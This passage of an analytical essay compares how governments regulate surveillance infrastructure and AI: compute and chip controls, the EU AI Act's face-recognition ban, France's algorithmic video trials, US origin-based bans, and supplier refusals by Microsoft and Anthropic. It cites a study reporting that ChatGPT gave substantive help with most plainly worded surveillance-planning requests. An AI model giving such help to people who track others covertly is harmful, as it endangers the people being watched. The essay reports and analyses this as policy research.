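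SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six that officials had formally dismantled. Amsterdam had compared it with the existing way of choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and published results showing that it did worse. Sania and colleagues think that setting out clear criteria and test data before a launch makes it easier for officials to withdraw a system without losing face. One case is thin support for this idea, but San Diego's experience fits it. The board there complained in 2023 that the police had not said which results would count as success. Three years later the council had no agreed measure for judging the cameras, and based its decision on trust.

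## Regulating infrastructure compared with regulating models

San Diego's council knew how many cameras the city had and which companies ran them, so it could get them shut off within days. A ban on one kind of software would have been harder to enforce, because nobody standing under a camera can tell which software is analyzing the footage. Researchers who worry about the most advanced AI models have made a similar but much more detailed argument for regulating hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control AI more easily through its chips than through data or algorithms. Their reasons can also be used to check whether cameras and databases are good points of control.

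### Why chips are easier to control than software

The paper gives four reasons. AI chips are detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of them in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, so it needs a large building, permits and a big power connection. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can stop other people from using it. Data and software are much less excludable, since taking down the original file doesn't remove the copies. Chips are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, only a few companies supply them. When the paper came out, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

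Of the inputs and outputs of AI training that the paper compares, only computing power scores high on all four tests. Data scores low on detectability and concentration of supply, and trained models score low on detectability and quantifiability.

But surveillance rarely needs a cluster of 20,000 chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and the processor in a license plate reader isn't one of them. They recommend that governments not regulate small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, and acknowledge that chip controls can't reliably restrict small specialised models.

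Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out a related gap. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but AI capabilities increasingly depend on how people run a model after training, and some capable models now run on consumer hardware. Chip controls can therefore affect who trains a leading model, but they have little effect on who searches a city's video. They would matter more for a very large job, such as transcribing a whole population's phone calls.

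### The same tests for cameras, data, networks and clouds

A camera on a pole is usually easy to see, although San Diego's 2016 contract specified cameras that nobody could see from outside. Detecting what a camera does with its pictures is much harder, because one that streams everything to a server can look just like one that keeps everything on its own chip.

Stored data are even harder to find. A plate reader that records 10,000 cars a day, at 200 bytes per record, would produce about 730 megabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Searches between agencies can't be seen from the street either, but they leave logs, which reporters used to find the immigration searches in Virginia. Cloud data centres are enormous, but an outsider can't see who rents them or for what.

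Excluding people works best where a company runs the system day to day. For example, nearly all of San Diego's officers lost access to Flock the day after the vote. A cloud provider can also close a customer's account. A city can keep cameras off its lampposts, but nobody can realistically stop people from owning them. Exclusion works only partly for stored data, because the holder can refuse a request but can't get back copies already made.

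Most of this infrastructure is easy to count, but the numbers can mislead. Waymo's newest cars have fewer than half as many cameras as the previous generation, but each camera sees more. Days of retention are a better measure for stored data, and an operator with good logs can count searches and outside agencies exactly. Cloud providers measure usage closely because they charge for it. None of these figures shows what the usage was for, so a search for a stolen car counts the same as a search for an officer's former partner.

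Many firms make cameras, and anyone with a hard disk can store data. Flock has more than 5,000 customer communities, but Axon and Motorola sell similar systems. Only the cloud business resembles the chip industry in being dominated by a few firms. Sastry and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models.

Cameras and databases need a fifth test because most of them run on software that the operator can change remotely. The test is whether an update, or a substitute from elsewhere, could make ineffective a rule that looked secure when lawmakers passed it. In the table below, the first four ratings for AI chips and trained models come from Sastry and colleagues. The other ratings are rough judgements.

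| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers | What could undo a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in data centres | High | High | High | High | Smuggling; algorithms that need fewer chips |
| Trained AI models | Low | Medium | Low | High (but low for plate and face recognition) | Copying or cheap retraining |
| Cameras | Medium | Low | High | Low | A software update; footage from someone else's camera |
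| Stored data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | A new retention setting, though not for data already deleted |
| Sharing networks | Medium | High | High | Medium | Another vendor; an agency that searches on someone else's behalf |
| Cloud services | Medium | High | High | High | Moving to another provider or to private servers |

Data-sharing networks and cloud services come closest to chips on these tests. Cameras do badly, but the tests measure how well a regulator could control everybody. A council deciding what to put on its own lampposts doesn't need to control the world's supply of cameras, because it can decline to buy any.

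Stored data do worst on the four original tests, but deletion is the only measure in the table that an operator can't reverse for past records. The tests measure how easily an inspector could catch someone breaking a rule, not how much the rule protects people when the operator obeys it. Police could break New Hampshire's three-minute limit on plate records without anyone on the street noticing, but if they obey it, old records pose almost no risk to drivers.

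Trained models are the hardest to regulate, although only a few suppliers make the leading ones. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features from a publicly released Meta model for $200 with one graphics chip. A police force that wants face recognition doesn't need a leading model, because free software is available.

### Europe's ban on live face recognition

Rules on software are still attractive, because many cameras have a good reason to be where they are. A railway operator needs to see its platforms so that staff notice when someone falls on the tracks. If police connect the same cameras to a face recognition system, they can look for one passenger among thousands. A limit on how long images are kept wouldn't prevent this, because the software could compare each face with a watchlist and send an alert even if every image were deleted within a second. To stop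 this without removing the cameras, lawmakers have to regulate what the software does.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, does so. It forbids police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in places open to the public, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
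- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country that wants to use these exceptions has to pass its own law, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though in urgent cases approval can come shortly after the use begins. The same article bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV. It also bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans apply regardless of how the operator got its cameras or what they were originally for. Britain, which is outside the EU, has no equivalent, and its police scan faces in crowds from vans.

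The ban's main weakness is that it covers only "real-time" use. The Act counts short delays as real time, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds. But if they search recorded video for a face the next day, the Act regulates the system as high-risk but doesn't ban it, even though the result for someone at a demonstration may be the same.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law against Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act, but that depended partly on whether police matched the faces during a march or afterwards. The Act also doesn't cover national security, and each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a police force that breaks the Act may face no fine. A short retention period for video would help, because police can't search footage that has been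 deleted.

### France's experiment with existing cameras

France has tried a narrower kind of software rule. Its law for the 2024 Olympics let the authorities use algorithms to spot certain events in video from existing cameras and drones at large sports and cultural gatherings. A decree listed eight such events, including abandoned luggage, a fire, a person on the ground and a dangerously dense crowd.

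An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, restates the strict limits. The software may not use biometric data, recognise faces or link its results to other databases. It may only draw an operator's attention to one of the listed events, and no alert can by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about a person. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the measure, subject to reservations about how officials should interpret it, according to its press release *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023).

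The trial was supposed to end in March 2025. The Sénat, the upper house, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the technology or abandoning it. Its full report notes that the authorities had tested very few products, for short periods, and that performance varied widely from one use to another. The software also had less to add during the Games because so many extra police were on the streets. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that opposes the technology, says the official evaluation committee had openly criticised the software's effectiveness and usefulness.

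Parliament extended the trial anyway, although its first attempt failed. Members had added an extension to a transport security bill, but the constitutional court struck it out in April 2025. La Quadrature du Net (2025) explains that the court found no direct or indirect link between the extension and the original bill. The ruling was about parliamentary procedure, so members could try again, and they put an extension to the end of 2027 into the law for the 2030 Winter Olympics. One speaker in an Assemblée nationale committee noted that the proposed period would end before those Games began, but still thought it long enough because an experiment is not supposed to go on forever.

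In July 2026 parliament adopted a broad security law, RIPOST, which extends the experiment to 31 December 2030. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the constitutional court upheld most of the law in August and struck down several parts. The court left the extension in place, so an experiment planned to last less than two years will now last more than seven.

RIPOST also allows the software to run in more places. The text that the Sénat adopted on 21 July adds buildings and public places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, from a list that the interior minister draws up. Where the risk comes from exceptional circumstances, an authorisation lasts three months, and La Quadrature du Net says that officials can keep renewing it. If the risk is permanent, the software may run for as long as the cameras are authorised.

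The limits on what the software may do, including the ban on face recognition, have held for three years, while the limits on where and for how long it may run have been loosened twice. The Sénat's text rewrites the paragraphs on places and dates but leaves unchanged the one that forbids biometric data and links to other databases. A clear ban may be easier to defend than an end date, because legislators who let an experiment lapse have to explain why they are taking a tool away from the police. Three years is a short test, though, and the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026), a page that tracks a bill from the Sénat, shows that the bill's sponsors already want to bring algorithmic video into general use.

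The law also did little to stop illegal use. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), the record of a debate on the Winter Olympics bill, one speaker says some towns were already running such software illegally. According to La Quadrature du Net, shops are also using it to catch thieves, even though France's highest administrative court and data protection regulator have found this unlawful. The Assemblée nationale has adopted a bill that would legalise this, but it has stalled, and negotiators from the two houses kept a similar amendment out of RIPOST.

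However, access to software doesn't always lead to heavy use. An official report on the website Vie publique found that French police and gendarmes had rarely used an expensive video analysis program they had owned since 2015. It counted only 57 working licences and questioned whether the program had been worth the money.

French legislators treated rules on infrastructure no more carefully than rules on models. La Quadrature du Net reports that the RIPOST law extends the retention of plate reader data to one year, lets officials consult the history outside a judicial investigation and makes it easier to use cameras belonging to towns and car parks. Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) describes the intelligence services' access to these data as, in effect, a new intelligence technique. The law left the ban on face recognition alone but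 greatly weakened the limits on stored plate data, which is evidence against the view that rules on infrastructure are inherently harder to weaken.

### What a chatbot will help to plan

AI companies also make rules for their own models, and failures of these rules can be harder to notice. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests, and with 73 of 110 requests overall. The rate was 80% for planning physical infrastructure such as camera networks, and lowest, at 44%, for disinformation and censorship.

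These rates describe one set of requests to the versions of ChatGPT available between March and May 2026, and Hussain says the set is not a representative sample. They also don't show that all the help was improper. A transport engineer on a legitimate project and someone who wants to follow dissidents might both ask how far apart to put cameras, and the company would see the same question from each. A city's procurement office has an advantage over the company because it at least knows who is asking for the cameras and where they will go.

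Ansari looked at 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people use AI models. Fifteen use technology that major providers already have in production, but Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Retraining a model can also remove the controls inside it. Rules on software therefore work best on operators that broadly want to comply, such as a police force that expects a judge to ask how it found a suspect. They are much harder to enforce against a secret service with its own servers.

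### Bans by country of origin

The United States has recently adopted several rules on infrastructure, but most of them concern where a machine comes from. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans the sale of passenger cars with certain Chinese or Russian technology, covering the software that drives a car and the systems that connect it to outside networks. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control can't sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

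In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its list of products that threaten national security. New models on the list can't get the approval they need to be sold, but Americans may keep flying the drones they own, and shops may still sell models the commission has already approved. A bill that two senators introduced in March 2026 would stop federal agencies from buying or using ground robots from companies with ties to China and other adversaries.

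The worry behind these measures is reasonable. A car or drone can send its recordings abroad, Chinese law requires companies to help with the state's intelligence work, and a manufacturer that can update a machine remotely could disable it. Rules on origin are also fairly easy to enforce by the standards Sastry and colleagues use for chips, because customs officers can find imported goods, count them and turn them away.

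Rules that restrict equipment by country of origin don't limit what it records, how long anyone keeps the recordings or who may buy them. General Motors, an American company, sold American drivers' locations to an American data broker. Flock is also American. Waymo builds its Ojai robotaxi on a vehicle from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr and fits its own sensors and driving software in the United States. That arrangement may keep the footage away from China, but Waymo still has footage of pedestrians on its servers. A police department that replaces its Chinese drones with American ones can film people in their gardens just as easily.

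A 2024 law on data brokers has the same gap. It forbids brokers to transfer Americans' sensitive data, including precise locations, to China and other adversaries or to companies under their control. Congress evidently accepted that a record of someone's movements is dangerous in the wrong hands, but the law restricts buyers by nationality, so an American police department or insurer can still buy the data.

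These measures might make domestic reuse more likely, though probably only slightly, because they protect American manufacturers from cheaper competitors and help them build larger fleets. A more practical concern is that politicians can cite such a ban as proof that they have dealt with surveillance by cars and drones, when they have dealt only with surveillance by foreigners.

### Suppliers that refuse

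Sometimes the supplier itself restricts a customer's use of its services. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company began a review, and on 25 September it announced that it had found evidence for parts of the report and had cut off some of the storage and AI services the unit was using.

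Microsoft could disable the services at once, but it said it had examined only its own business records, because it respects the privacy of customers' content. Those records showed how much storage the customer used but not what was in it, so journalists had to tell Microsoft what to look for. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit probably lost some time and money because of Microsoft's refusal but kept its archive. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

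Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused a customer before the disputed use had happened. It wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would not accept any restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these scattered details into a picture of anyone's life. Data brokers use this gap in American law, and Anthropic was in effect trying to close it with a contract limiting the software that would read the data.

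In early 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic challenged this in court. In August a federal court in California found that the designation made under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

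That reasoning could discourage other suppliers, because a company can enforce a limit on its model only if it keeps some influence over the model. The Pentagon also had another supplier available. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic, though it said its terms also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. I don't think either case shows that refusals are useless. Microsoft's refusal made a secret programme more awkward to run, and Anthropic's forced a public argument about a use of AI that would otherwise have been settled privately in a contract. But a refusal lasts only as long as the supplier can bear the consequences, and its competitors may not refuse too.

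### Whether the controls creep too

Regulators who monitor infrastructure also collect data, which officials could put to new uses. Sastry and colleagues discuss measures such as an international register of AI chips, identity checks on cloud customers, and chips that stop working if a regulator doesn't renew their licence. They warn that such tools could expose private information, leak trade secrets and help entrench authoritarian governments.

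Timing a message could show roughly where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a key that no other chip has and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. That is enough to tell whether a chip that should be in Texas is in Shanghai. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips for export. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for this purpose.

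For a chip in a data centre, the resulting record reveals almost nothing about any person. But Nvidia also sells chips for cars and robots, and the same check would track a car if servers were close enough to locate its chip precisely. Nobody appears to be proposing this, and following the paper's advice to exclude consumer hardware would prevent it. However, extending the check to cars would be a software change, so the protection would depend on lawmakers keeping to that advice.

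Identity checks could spread in a less obvious way if regulators gradually lowered the amount of computing that triggers a check. Each reduction would look like maintenance, much like a camera upgrade. Sastry and colleagues suggest checking only customers who buy an enormous amount of computing. In early 2024, the 10^26 operations that an American executive order used as its threshold would have cost at least $100 million to rent, far more than a typical university laboratory or start-up could afford. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given capability requires. If they cut it by a factor of three each year, the same capability would need about one eighty-first as much computing after four years, which would cost about $1.2 million at the same prices. A regulator that still wanted to cover everyone who could build such a model would have to check customers of that size,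 including many universities and start-ups.

The order has since been revoked, as Ansari notes. In January 2024, the Commerce Department separately proposed a broader identity requirement that would have made American cloud providers verify all their foreign customers, whatever they were computing.

Policing the use of models could be more intrusive than either of these. Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't. To catch people who ask ChatGPT for help with covert surveillance, OpenAI has to examine chat logs that also contain innocent questions, and a court can order it to keep those logs. Identity systems for software agents raise a similar problem when they let officials trace an agent to its owner.

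The records that such controls create need limits of their own. An audit log of plate searches is fairly safe because it mostly records what officers did, and officers are the people with the power to misuse the system. A register of cloud customers is riskier because it records private people and firms for the benefit of the state. Sastry and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible and periodically reviewing which hardware still needs controls. Such reviews depend on reviewers who are willing to let a measure end. When a French measure reached its expiry date, legislators extended it even though the results were inconclusive.
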